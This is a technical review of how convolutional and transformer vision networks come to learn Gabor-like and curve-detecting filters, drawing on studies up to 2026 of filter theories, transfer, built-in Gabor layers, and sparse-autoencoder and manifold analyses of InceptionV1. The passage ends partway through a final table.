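*Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023) proposes that the covariance of a network's first-layer filters is proportional to a table of the output's sensitivity to pairs of pixels. The sensitivity to one pixel is how much the output changes when that pixel changes. Each entry in the table is the product of the sensitivities to two pixels in a patch, averaged over patches. The paper reports high correlations between the table and the filter covariance in AlexNet, VGG and ResNet networks trained on ImageNet. The proposal covers every convolutional layer, with that layer's inputs in place of pixels. When the researchers used such tables to train a kernel machine, a different kind of model, it also developed edge detectors.

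Like the energy profile, this relation cannot distinguish a set of filters from the same filters mixed by a rotation. The sum of wₖwₖᵀ over all the filters is the same matrix in both cases, and the energy profile can be computed from that matrix. The relation also connects two properties of a trained network, its weights and its sensitivities, so it does not predict either from photographs alone.

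*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) replaces gradient descent with a direct calculation from input statistics weighted by the labels. For telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, the calculation produced first a colour filter, then localised contrast filters and edge-like filters. The true labels help select the filters in this calculation, whereas Chowers and Weiss found that random labels gave nearly the same energy profile. The results are compatible if the labels affect the shapes of individual filters more than the layer's total sensitivity, but neither paper tested this.

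The table compares what each theory derives about the filters.

| Theory | Frequency | Locality | Orientation | Network in the proof or derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitening (*What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*) | Yes, for the layer as a whole | No | No | One convolutional layer, no ReLU |
| Invariance (Marchetti and colleagues) | Waves, but not which ones | Excludes it | Each wave has one | Mainly single layers |
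| Contrastive learning (Torralba and Weiss) | Yes | Excludes it for simple alterations | Each wave has one | One convolutional layer |
| Pixel kurtosis (Lufkin and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | One unit with a ReLU |
| Hidden non-Gaussian direction (Ricci and colleagues) | No | No | No | One filter |

None of these theories derives a family of local, oriented filters for a deep ReLU network trained on photographs. The whitening formula fits such networks well, but only in their total sensitivity. ICA produces local, oriented filters from photographs, but the mathematics in the last row concerns how soon a method finds a hidden direction, whatever its shape. In 2025, Ricci and colleagues still called it an open challenge to design artificial data from which a model would learn such filters.

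## Up to 2026: other architectures, other training data and fixed first layers

The theories do not specify the exact filter shapes, so researchers have to measure how widely the finding holds. Since 2015, they have fitted the Gabor formula to trained filters, examined other network architectures, varied the training data, and replaced the learned filters with fixed ones.

### How closely trained filters fit the formula

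Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, fitted Gabor functions to the 64 first-layer filters, each 7×7 pixels, of a classifier trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. They had placed a single 11×11 filter before this layer to imitate the relay cells between the retina and the cortex, and it developed a round centre with an opposing surround during training. The 48 first-layer filters that fitted best had an average correlation of 0.93 with their Gabor functions, which means the functions account for roughly 86 percent of the variation in the weights.

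The average leaves out the 16 worst-fitting filters, so the figure for the whole layer must be lower. Some filters had complicated shapes that were neither Gabor functions nor blobs. The extra filter in front also helped. When the group removed it, the layer contained a mixture of oriented filters and round blobs. In *LGN-CNN*, an earlier study of the same design, Bertoni, Citti and Sarti (2019) compared the learned filters with Ringach's macaque cells and noticed that the added filter changed how elongated the Gabor shapes were.

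A correlation of 0.93 is also too low to single out the Gabor function. The five-pixel filter from the first section has the weights 0, −0.61, 0, 0.61, 0. The derivative of a bell curve of the same width, with its sign chosen to match, has the weights −0.27, −0.61, 0, 0.61, 0.27. The two have a correlation of 0.91, even though the derivative has only one dark and one light lobe, however far it extends. On a grid this small, "Gabor-like" therefore means little more than local and oriented. Ringach had the same difficulty with cells that showed only two or three stripes.

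### What fits into a 3×3 filter

VGG and many later networks begin with 3×3-pixel filters. Such a filter has nine weights per colour, compared with 49 for a 7×7 filter and 121 for an 11×11 one. It can still measure the direction in which brightness changes, but it is less selective than the larger filters.

When the odd filter with σ = 1, a wavelength of 4 and an aspect ratio of 0.5 is cropped to 3×3, an edge tilted by 45 degrees gives 68 percent of the maximum response. The figure is 47 percent for a 5×5 crop and about 40 percent for a 7×7 crop. Stretching the filter further along the edge, until all three rows of the 3×3 crop have equal weight, lowers its figure only to 67 percent.

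Selectivity for stripe width suffers more. The three-pixel filter −1, 0, 1 responds most strongly to upright stripes with a wavelength of four pixels, and stripes twice as wide still give 71 percent of that response. The wider odd filter from the first section (σ = 2), whose nonzero weights span seven pixels, gives only 33 percent. A three-pixel filter whose weights add up to zero also cannot respond most strongly to stripes with a wavelength longer than four pixels. Its response consists of an odd part proportional to sin(2π/λ) and an even part proportional to 1 − cos(2π/λ), and both grow as the wavelength λ shrinks towards four. An 11×11 filter has room for a full cycle of an eight-pixel wave, with some space for it to fade.

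Later layers can make up for this, because three successive 3×3 layers with a stride of one cover the same area as one 7×7 filter. The lack of recognisable Gabor functions in a 3×3 first layer is thus weak evidence that the network does without them. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) describes a VGG-11 network retrained with 7×7 filters to make them easier to interpret, and the spatial patterns came out fairly smooth in every layer. The choice of 3×3 filters may also matter less to the network: on CIFAR-10, deep VGG networks did about as well with a frozen random first layer, according to *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*

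### Depthwise filters resemble Gaussian derivatives

An ordinary convolutional filter detects a spatial pattern and mixes channels in the same step. A depthwise-separable layer first applies one single-slice filter to each channel, then mixes the results with a 1×1 convolution. Researchers can display a depthwise filter as a small grey image at any depth in the network, but what it detects still depends on what its input channel represents.

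In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) collected more than a million 7×7 depthwise filters from networks trained on ImageNet. They trained an autoencoder to compress each filter to a single number, labelled ranges of that number by eye, and used those ranges to sort the filters. Many clusters resembled a difference of Gaussians, which is a narrow bell curve minus a wider one and looks like a spot surrounded by a ring of opposite sign. Others resembled the first and second derivatives of this shape, which respond to edges and bars, and a few looked like crosses.

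The sorting covered 97 percent of the filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, 81 percent in HorNet, 79 percent in MogaNet and 57 percent in ConvMixer. But the criterion was loose. A filter counted as sorted if its correlation with one of the autoencoder's patterns was at least 0.7, so the pattern may account for only half the variation in the filter's weights.

Babaiee and colleagues saw no such structure in the ordinary filters of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. Filter size may explain part of the difference, since VGG's filters became smooth at 7×7.

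A later paper reduced the collection to eight patterns. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, began with 50 patterns from an autoencoder and repeatedly removed the one whose loss hurt the accuracy of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny least. They then searched again around the ten best. To test the final eight, they replaced every depthwise filter in a trained network with the closest of the eight, multiplied by one constant and shifted by another:

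| Network | Depthwise filters | Original accuracy | With eight patterns | With eight random filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 76.7% | 0.10% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 82.8% | 0.09% |

The network was not retrained after the replacement. The last column is at chance for 1,000 categories, but almost any network would perform at chance if its weights were swapped for unrelated ones. The test measures how close the eight patterns are to what the network had learned, but it does not show whether a network could have learned to work with different filters.

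Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, identified six of the eight as approximate first derivatives of a Gaussian, along the horizontal or vertical axis. The other two are a round blob and a sharpening filter. None is diagonal and none has the repeated stripes of a Gabor filter with a wide envelope. Diagonal edges need no filter of their own if later weights can combine the two axes, since the derivative in direction φ is

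cos φ · (horizontal derivative) + sin φ · (vertical derivative)

Lindeberg and colleagues caution that this holds only loosely here, because the depthwise filters act on different channels and the network never adds their outputs for the same input.

They also trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with the filters frozen. It reached 82.70 percent with the eight learned patterns and 82.55 percent with eight idealised ones calculated from formulas, only slightly below the 82.79 percent it reached with trainable filters. But the remaining weights started from a pre-trained network, and the assignment of patterns to channels came from a fully trained network, so the frozen models depended a good deal on models that had learned their filters.

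### Are deep spatial filters general?

Yosinski and colleagues had found that features from later layers transfer poorly between man-made and natural categories. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with ConvNeXt Tiny in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* and got a different result. A network trained on the natural categories reached 86.9 percent accuracy both with its own depthwise filters and with frozen ones from a network trained on the man-made categories. Shuffling the transferred filters across layers lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, and copying the filters of the first three layers into all the others did not lower it.

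They took this as evidence against the view that deep filters are specialised. But Yosinski and colleagues froze whole layers, including the weights that combine channels, whereas in the ConvNeXt experiment only the spatial patterns were frozen and the network learned the channel-combining weights afresh. In a simple depthwise-separable layer with 768 channels and 7×7 filters, the spatial patterns take up 37,632 weights and the channel-combining part 589,824, so only 6 percent of the weights are frozen. Units for cats and for cars could use the same few edge patterns and combine them in entirely different ways.

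The group also tested ordinary convolutional networks, which is closer to the 2014 experiment by Yosinski and colleagues. ResNet-50 kept 92.5 percent of its accuracy when all 49 convolutional layers came from a network trained on the other set of categories. Smaller ResNets kept much less, and some came close to the 2014 result. The steep loss that Yosinski and colleagues measured therefore depended partly on the network they used.

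### Patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer first multiplies each patch of the image, often 16×16 pixels, by a matrix of weights. This step, the patch embedding, is a convolution whose stride equals its filter size, so its filters can also be viewed as images. Because the filters move a whole patch at a time and an edge can fall anywhere in a patch, a local Gabor filter at one position in the patch would miss most edges. The layer would need copies of that filter at many positions, while an ordinary convolutional layer needs only one copy.

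ConvNeXt and several other recent convolutional networks borrowed this design and begin with a patching layer, which in ConvNeXt uses patches of 4×4 pixels. *Unveiling the Unseen* mentions in passing that such layers learn Gabor-like filters, but Babaiee and colleagues did not analyze these layers.

There is less evidence for transformers. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who introduced the vision transformer in 2020, displayed the principal components of its patch filters, which look like a set of patterns for describing fine structure within a patch. These components, like an energy profile, cannot show whether individual filters are local. In the early attention layers, where patches exchange information, some units drew mainly on nearby patches and others on most of the image. A transformer can therefore learn to work locally without being forced to by a convolutional design, which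 is consistent with the oriented curve features that researchers later found in a transformer's second layer.

### Training data and training targets

The transfer experiments with depthwise filters also covered seven image collections, including hand-drawn sketches. Babaiee and colleagues trained a small ConvNeXt on each collection, then froze its depthwise filters and trained the remaining weights on another. Filters from larger collections usually did better, regardless of what the images showed. On a set of about 4,000 photographs of cats and dogs, the network reached 52.4 percent accuracy with frozen filters from the same photographs and 63.9 percent with filters from 50,000 sketches. On a set of 75,000 food photographs, the sketch filters lowered accuracy by 1.2 points and the cat-and-dog filters lowered it by 9.1. Useful spatial filters can therefore come from drawings as well as photographs,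 and a small set of photographs may be a poor source.

The training target can change the first layer even when the images stay the same. An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so it captures moving outlines and leaves uniform areas blank. *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, September 2026) used a network trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet as a teacher. The student, a ResNet-34, received ordinary colour photographs and learned to reproduce the category probabilities that the teacher gave for the matching recordings. A second student learned from a mixture of the teacher's probabilities and the true labels.

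Kihara and colleagues averaged two correlations over the 64 first-layer filters. The colour correlation compares a filter's red, green and blue slices, and is high for grey filters. The neighbour correlation compares adjacent weights, and is high for smooth filters. In a long one-dimensional wave, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.39 at a wavelength of 5.4 pixels and 0.58 at 6.6. The fourth column of the table gives the proportion of decisions that followed shape when pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. For people, this proportion is 0.959.

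| Training target | Colour correlation | Neighbour correlation | Shape decisions | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.549 | 0.391 | 0.212 | 73.9% |
| Labels and teacher | 0.544 | 0.398 | 0.375 | 69.7% |
| Teacher only | 0.747 | 0.575 | 0.487 | 53.5% |

The student that learned only from the teacher developed greyer and smoother filters, including clear Gabor shapes. This appears to conflict with Chowers and Weiss's finding that random labels hardly change a first layer's energy profile. But the input also differed. The teacher-only student saw plain central crops, while the other two networks also trained on photographs with random crops, distortions and erased patches.

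Kihara and colleagues argue that these alterations are unlikely to have shaped the filters, but they did not check by training a network on true labels with plain crops. Their argument is open to doubt because Torralba and Weiss had found that stronger alterations made first-layer filters much more localised, though in contrastive training. The change may have come from the teacher's outlines, the plainer input or both.

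### Networks with Gabor filters built in

If trained networks learn Gabor-like filters anyway, an engineer could supply them from the start. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2019) reports that Alekseev and Bobe did this with adjustable Gabor functions in AlexNet's first layer and matched the ordinary network's accuracy on ImageNet. Equal accuracy shows that Gabor filters are sufficient for AlexNet's first layer, but showing that they are necessary would require other filters of the same size to fail.

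Built-in filters might help more when training data are limited. Morita and Okuno tested this in January 2026 with 8,400 pictures of ten objects on a turntable, taken from four distances and five heights. They trained each network on pictures from one distance and tested it on the other three. The Gabor filters had four orientations and came in three sets. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the four training distances, with five runs for each.

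| Input to the network | AlexNet | MobileNetV2 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain greyscale image | 61.92% | 87.37% | 92.06% |
| One phase, one scale | 66.04% | 86.43% | 88.24% |
| Two phases, one scale | 66.33% | 87.57% | 91.08% |
| Two phases, two scales | 68.59% | 88.85% | 94.39% |

All three sets helped AlexNet, the network with the fewest layers. In ResNet18, the two simpler sets lowered accuracy, probably because fixed filters discard information that a deeper network can use. Most of the gain from the richest set came with training pictures taken at 47 centimetres, where accuracy rose from 83.47 to 91.36 percent. At the other three distances, it changed by less than two points. Morita and Okuno also trained simple classifiers on the output of each block of ResNet18, and accuracy peaked at an earlier block with Gabor input. A network that receives edges as input may therefore need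 fewer layers, though this was tested only on ten objects photographed in a darkroom.

Pérez and colleagues studied adversarial attacks, which change each pixel very slightly in the way most likely to cause an error. They replaced the first layer or layers of several networks with Gabor layers, fixing the filters' orientations and letting training adjust the other parameters. In VGG16 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 23.63 to 30.11 percent when no pixel could change by more than 8/255 of the full range. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 92.03 to 91.35 percent. A Wide-ResNet trained on pictures of house numbers barely improved under the same attack (1.02 to 1.03 percent), and AlexNet on CIFAR-100 became slightly less accurate under a weaker attack.

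Their explanation is that Gabor layers limit how much a small change in the input can alter the output. The limit is the layer's Lipschitz constant L, which satisfies

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for any two inputs x and y. They derived a formula for L from the parameters of the Gabor function and added a term to the training objective that pushes L down. In LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, accuracy under a strong attack was 4.39 percent with ordinary filters, 7.94 percent with Gabor filters and 22.69 percent with the added term.

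That term narrows the envelope, in the limit to a single pixel. So the largest gain came from making the filters less like edge detectors, which suggests that a low Lipschitz constant matters more than the Gabor shape. The Gabor layers also contain an extra ReLU and a 1×1 convolution, so comparing them with ordinary layers does not isolate the effect of filter shape.

VOneNet goes further in imitating the cortex. Its front end has a fixed bank of Gabor filters, followed by nonlinear steps modelled on simple and complex cells and by random noise like that in real neurons. Versions based on ResNet-50, AlexNet and CORnet-S kept most of the original networks' accuracy on ImageNet and resisted attacks and common image faults substantially better. The developers analysed the front end's components and found that they worked together and that different ones helped against different disturbances.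 The gain is therefore evidence for the combination, including the noise, rather than for Gabor filters alone.

Fixed banks without this machinery have also helped. Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021) argue in *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation* that networks reach high scores partly through shortcuts, such as relying on texture. In this line of work, fixed Gabor banks improved accuracy on new kinds of test image by around 20 to 30 percent compared with standard networks trained end to end.

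Ordinary training already produces Gabor-like filters, but a trained first layer also contains colour detectors, irregular filters and filters for very fine detail. A fixed Gabor bank removes these, and some of its benefit may come from the information the network can no longer use. *Adding biological constraints to CNNs makes image classification more human-like and robust*, by Malhotra, Evans and Bowers, shows that ordinary networks readily learn fine, high-frequency patterns if these happen to predict the category.

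### Edge filters serve texture as well as shape

Networks trained on ImageNet tend to follow texture over outline when the two conflict, even though their first layers are full of edge detectors. The ResNet-34 with true labels followed texture in nearly four out of five decisions. A 7×7 filter covers too little of the picture to distinguish the outline of a cat from a strand of its fur, so it responds to both. Later weights determine whether the network uses the long contour or the repeated strands. In InceptionV1's line detectors, for example, some weights suppress the response to parallel stripes.

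Results from the event-camera students support this. In the student trained on the mixture, shape decisions rose from 0.212 to 0.375, while the first layer's two correlations barely changed. Kihara and colleagues compared the students' filters layer by layer and found the clearest sign of the teacher's influence in the group of layers just after the first. They also cut photographs into squares and shuffled the squares, which preserves local texture but breaks up the outline. As the squares got smaller, accuracy fell more steeply for the event-trained students than for the ordinary network.

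A network can also favour shape over texture when the two conflict without being better at recognising objects by shape. A network trained to withstand adversarial attacks followed shape most often of all those compared, in 57 percent of decisions. But it recognised only 21.3 percent of the drawings in a collection of sketches, which contain little texture, while the ordinary network recognised 23.7 percent.

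## 2024–2026: curve detectors re-examined with sparse autoencoders and manifolds

The studies of 2020 and 2021 used individual neurons as their units of analysis, although Olah's team already knew that many neurons in InceptionV1 respond to several unrelated things. Later researchers used sparse autoencoders to find directions in a layer's activation space, and found curve detectors that no single neuron represents. A method from 2026 finds groups of directions, including one that covers curves of every orientation. This raises the question of whether InceptionV1 has many curve detectors or one continuous representation of curves.

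### Superposition

A layer with n neurons has only n directions at right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed in small trained networks that a layer can use these extra directions to hold more features than it has neurons, if each feature is rarely active.

For example, two neurons can hold five features if the features' directions are spaced 72 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, measuring along the five directions gives

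1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

When only the first feature is active, a later layer that subtracts 0.31 and applies a ReLU gets 0.69 for that feature and zero for the rest, which identifies the right feature but understates its size. If the first and third features are active together, however, they measure only 0.19 each, while the second, which is absent, measures 0.62. The later layer then detects only the second feature and misses the two that are active. The neurons are also hard to interpret, because a neuron aligned with the first feature responds weakly to the second and fifth as well.

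### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) receives a layer's activations x and has to rebuild them from a few active features. For each feature i it learns a direction dᵢ, and an encoder calculates how strongly the feature is present:

f = ReLU(Wx + c)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts W, c, b and the directions to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises active features. Multiplying by the length of dᵢ prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Olshausen and Field's sparse coding has the same trade-off, but an SAE calculates the strengths in one step instead of searching for them.

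The penalty can lead the SAE to learn meaningful directions rather than single neurons. In the earlier example, two neurons each respond to one breed of dog and also to cars, so a car produces the activations (1, 1). Describing these with one feature per neuron takes strengths that add up to 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature along the diagonal, with direction (0.71, 0.71), reconstructs the car equally well with a strength of 1.41. The SAE can therefore reduce the penalty by giving cars a feature of their own.

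### The missing curve detectors

Gorton trained SAEs on the first five layers of InceptionV1, using activations from ten positions in each ImageNet image. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often. Each SAE trained on about 5 billion activations.

| Layer | Neurons | SAE features | Penalty λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 128 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
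| conv2d1 | 64 | 256 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 768 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| mixed3a, 3×3 branch | 128 | 1,024 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| mixed3b, 5×5 branch | 96 | 768 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Gorton interpreted features by looking at optimised images and at photographs from ten levels of activation, not only the strongest. This partly answers Szegedy and colleagues' objection that the most strongly activating images look coherent for almost any direction.

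In conv2d1, feature 196 responded fairly consistently to a gradual change in brightness. Neuron 44 contributes most to it. This is the unclassified unit mentioned earlier, which mixes brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabors. The SAE separated these into different features. In mixed3b, neuron 376 responds to boundaries and prefers fur on one side. The SAE split it into a general boundary detector and one for fur, both with the same orientation.

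In tests with drawn curves, some of the curve features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations that fall between the ones those neurons prefer.

A weighted sum of neurons can fill a gap in this way. Suppose neuron A prefers curves facing 0 degrees and neuron B prefers 60 degrees, and each responds with the cosine of the angle from its preference, or zero if that is negative. The combination

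max(0, A + B − 1.5)

gives 0.23 for a curve at 30 degrees and zero at 0 and 60 degrees, so it detects only curves that lie between the two neurons' preferences. Other weights would move its peak to 20 or 41 degrees. The possibility of building such a detector is therefore no evidence that the network uses it. Gorton's result is stronger than that, since the SAE found these directions from ordinary photographs without any information about curves, but it still doesn't show that later layers treat them as separate features.

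The double curve detectors, which Olah's team had counted on to help cover the gaps, were likely candidates for superposition. One of them, 3b:359, contributed mainly to three SAE features, one for each of its two curves and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that this third feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with larger penalties. As the penalty increased, the strongest response of the double-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose.

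This is what the penalty calculation predicts if each curve also activates another neuron. Suppose a left curve activates 3b:359 and a neuron P, with strength 1 each, and a right curve activates 3b:359 and a neuron Q. Representing the left curve with a double-curve feature plus P gives a penalty of 2, while a dedicated left-curve feature gives 1.41. This difference matters more as the penalty's weight increases. The experiment supports the view that 3b:359 combines two separate features. But the same penalty can divide a continuous range of curves into pieces, so splitting at a higher weight doesn't prove that the pieces were separate in the network.

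Gorton described the work as a very early report and chose examples instead of measuring how many features were easy to interpret.

### Features that cross branches

For mixed3a and mixed3b, Gorton trained each SAE on only one branch of the layer, to save computing time and on the assumption that a feature would stay in the branch with the most suitable filter size. Gorton later corrected this assumption in an appendix. In an SAE trained on all of mixed3b, no feature belonged entirely to the 5×5 branch. The feature most concentrated there had about 80 percent of its positive weight in that branch, some had almost none, and many seemed to spread across branches.

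Curve detectors were among the features most concentrated in the 5×5 branch, so the correction affects them less than it affects other features. The features Gorton had already found remain valid, but an SAE trained on one branch can't find features that also depend on neurons outside it.

In a follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) looked for branch specialization in the next five layers by training SAEs on the whole of each layer from mixed4a to mixed4e. These SAEs keep only the 32 strongest features for each activation instead of using a sparsity penalty. In mixed4a, features in the 5×5 branch responded to complex geometric shapes. In mixed4b and mixed4c, they often responded to animals facing a certain way or in a certain part of the picture, and in mixed4d and mixed4e, they often responded to particular kinds of dog.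 Colour features in mixed4d were concentrated in a 1×1 branch.

This fits the specialisation that Voss, Goh and colleagues had reported, but the evidence is mostly selected examples. The animal features in mixed4d also had only about 40 to 60 percent of their weight in the 5×5 branch, so the branch is only a rough guide to what a feature does.

### Treating rotated copies as one feature

Neurons and ordinary SAE features have no labels linking them to their rotated copies. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) builds this link into training. For each position in mixed3b, the method collects the activations for 32 versions of the image (16 rotations and their mirror images). It then learns features that predict all 32 sets of activations from those of the original image alone. Each feature has 32 directions, one for each version, and comparing them shows which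 transformations leave the feature unchanged.

Curve features returned to their starting direction only after a full turn, while a line feature did so after half a turn because a line looks the same upside down. The features also formed clearer groups than those of an ordinary SAE, and the groups largely matched the families that Olah's team had identified by hand. However, researchers have to choose the transformations beforehand, so they can't use the method to discover that orientation is the property that varies.

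### One block for all curves

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, dropped the requirement that a feature be a single direction. Their block-sparse featurizers group directions into blocks, and all the directions in a block can be active at once. The method limits how many blocks are active but does not penalise how an active block's strength is divided among its directions. Nick Cammarata, who worked on the original curve detector study, was on the team.

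In a block with two directions, a curve facing 0 degrees with strength 2 has the coordinates (2, 0), one facing 90 degrees has (0, 2), and one facing 45 degrees has (1.41, 1.41). All three have length 2, so the length measures how strongly a curve is present, and the position around the circle gives its orientation. An ordinary SAE with the same two directions would have a sparsity penalty of 2 for each of the first two curves and 2.83 for the third. Adding a separate feature at 45 degrees could reduce the third penalty to 2. A block's penalty depends on the length, which is already 2 for all three curves, so an extra feature would not reduce it.

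The version used for the curves, the Grassmannian featurizer, works as follows:

1. It multiplies the activation by each block's directions, which are at right angles to each other within a block. The resulting coordinates can be positive or negative.
2. It calculates the length of each block's list of coordinates.
3. It keeps the blocks with the greatest lengths and sets the others to zero.
4. It rebuilds the activation from the remaining coordinates and the same directions, apart from one overall scaling factor.

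Fel and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data made by adding together points from known circles, spheres and other shapes. The block methods accounted for 93 to 97 percent of the variance of each hidden shape, compared with 53 percent for an ordinary SAE. The data exactly satisfied the method's assumptions, so the test shows that the method works when those assumptions hold, but not whether they hold in InceptionV1.

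They then trained the featurizer on InceptionV1 with blocks of 16 directions and presented drawn curves in every orientation. One block stayed active through the full rotation, and its 16 coordinates traced a closed loop, the curve manifold. Each of the ten neurons and each SAE feature covered only a section of this loop.

### What the Fourier modes mean

Fel and colleagues split the loop into Fourier modes, which are waves that repeat a whole number of times as the curve turns through 360 degrees. The first mode repeats once, the second twice and the third three times. The table gives the cosine part of each mode, and a sine part fills in the positions between.

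| Curve direction | First mode | Second mode | Third mode | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 60° | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 120° | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 180° | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 240° | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 300° | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |

A mode's share of the variance is proportional to the square of its amplitude. If one coordinate of the block were 3 cos θ + cos 2θ, the first mode would account for 90 percent of that coordinate's variance and the second for 10 percent. Across the whole curve block, the first three modes accounted for 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variance.

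The first mode alone would place the orientations on a plain circle. The higher modes make it easier to tell similar orientations apart. In the table, a unit that used only the first mode would still give half its maximum response to a curve rotated 60 degrees from its preferred orientation. A unit that added all three modes and applied a ReLU would give 3 for its preferred curve and zero for the other five.

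The second mode has the same value for curves that face opposite ways, such as an arch and a bowl. It encodes the orientation of the line through the middle of the curve but not the side to which the curve bends. A unit with the response 0.35 cos θ + 0.65 cos 2θ gives 1 for its preferred curve and 0.3 for the opposite one. Olah's team saw this kind of weaker second response in the early curve detectors.

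Fel and colleagues use this to explain why some families of units repeat after 180 degrees instead of 360, and describe those units as reading from the second mode. But within one layer, the block's coordinates are computed from the neurons' activations, as weighted sums. It is more accurate to say that units that respond to opposite directions contribute to the second mode, and that later units could use it.

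### Are separate curve features an artefact?

Fel and colleagues conclude that the many SAE curve features come from the method rather than the network. They regard both the neurons and the SAE features as fragments of a single manifold. The argument is stronger for the SAE features than for the neurons.

An SAE has a clear incentive to divide a circle. If it describes every point on a circle of radius 1 exactly, using the nearest two of n evenly spaced directions, the average sum of the strengths is

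tan(π/n) / (π/n)

The penalty is 1.27 for four directions, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 24, so adding features reduces it even though the circle has only two dimensions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on such a circle and found that the SAEs kept dividing it more finely, up to dozens of features.

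But when the points also varied in strength, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped improving at about two features per dimension. The likely reason is that the encoder's threshold is fixed, so a feature can't respond to the same narrow range of directions at every strength. For example, a feature that responds within 20 degrees of its preferred direction at strength 1 needs a threshold of 0.94. At strength 2 it responds within 62 degrees, and at 0.5 it never responds. Curves in photographs vary in contrast and clarity, so InceptionV1 is probably closer to the case with varying strength, which weakens the claim that SAEs would divide its curve manifold without limit.

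Michaud and colleagues also trained an SAE with 7,680 features on mixed3b, and many of the features pointed in almost the same direction as another feature. This could mean that the SAE divided a manifold finely, but it could equally mean that the SAE learned duplicate features, which this kind of training does little to prevent.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

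- In *capture*, a small fixed group of features is active for every point, and their strengths together give the position.
- In *shattering*, each feature covers a separate region, and few are active at once.
- In *dilution*, many features overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole.

On artificial data with known shapes, the SAE captured the shapes best when it could use about four features at once. With fewer, it tended to shatter the shapes, and with more, it diluted them. The number of curve features an SAE learns therefore depends partly on its settings.

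In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, five types of SAE all produced dilution for properties such as temperature and the day of the week. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where much of this work took place, reports that one temperature feature responded to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Someone looking at only one of these features would miss the scale that connects them. These experiments support the claim that SAEs often break up continuous properties, but none of them measured how SAEs divide InceptionV1's curve features.

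### The neurons divide the curves too

The ten curve neurons existed before anyone trained an SAE, so the sparsity penalty can't have created them. InceptionV1 also treats neurons differently from other directions, because its ReLU acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have the values 0.71 and −0.71, the ReLU changes them to 0.71 and 0, which reduces the length of the pair from 1 to 0.71. If the axes were first rotated by 45 degrees, the same pair would be 1 and 0, and the ReLU would leave it unchanged.

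Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) discusses whether some features are a particularly natural way to describe a manifold. Every point on a manifold defines a direction, so there are infinitely many candidates, and geometry alone gives no reason to prefer any of them. For neurons, the ReLU provides a reason. A curve neuron's output is nonzero only for curves near its own orientation, so the network divides the range of curves into sections. A block-sparse featurizer doesn't account for this because it measures only a block's length, which stays the same when the block's axes rotate.

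In an earlier note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Olah and Joshua Batson asked why InceptionV1 uses about ten neurons for curves when two, for the sine and cosine of the angle, could specify any orientation. They trained small networks on features arranged around a circle and varied how finely the networks had to distinguish positions. They found hints that networks may divide a continuous property into discrete units on their own, which they called "emergent discretization". They described the work as extremely preliminary and thought the finest division might be a failure of training. If the effect is real, the division into separate curve detectors comes from the network and is not merely a distortion introduced by researchers.

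Fel and colleagues' test of the Fourier modes does not settle this. Any loop can be written as a sum of Fourier modes, so they wanted to rule out that the higher modes came from noise or from the method itself. They replaced everything except the first mode in the network's response with random noise of the same total strength and passed the result through the same block.

| Response | First mode | Second | Third | Fourth |
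|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's response to curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Curve block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| First mode only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First mode plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

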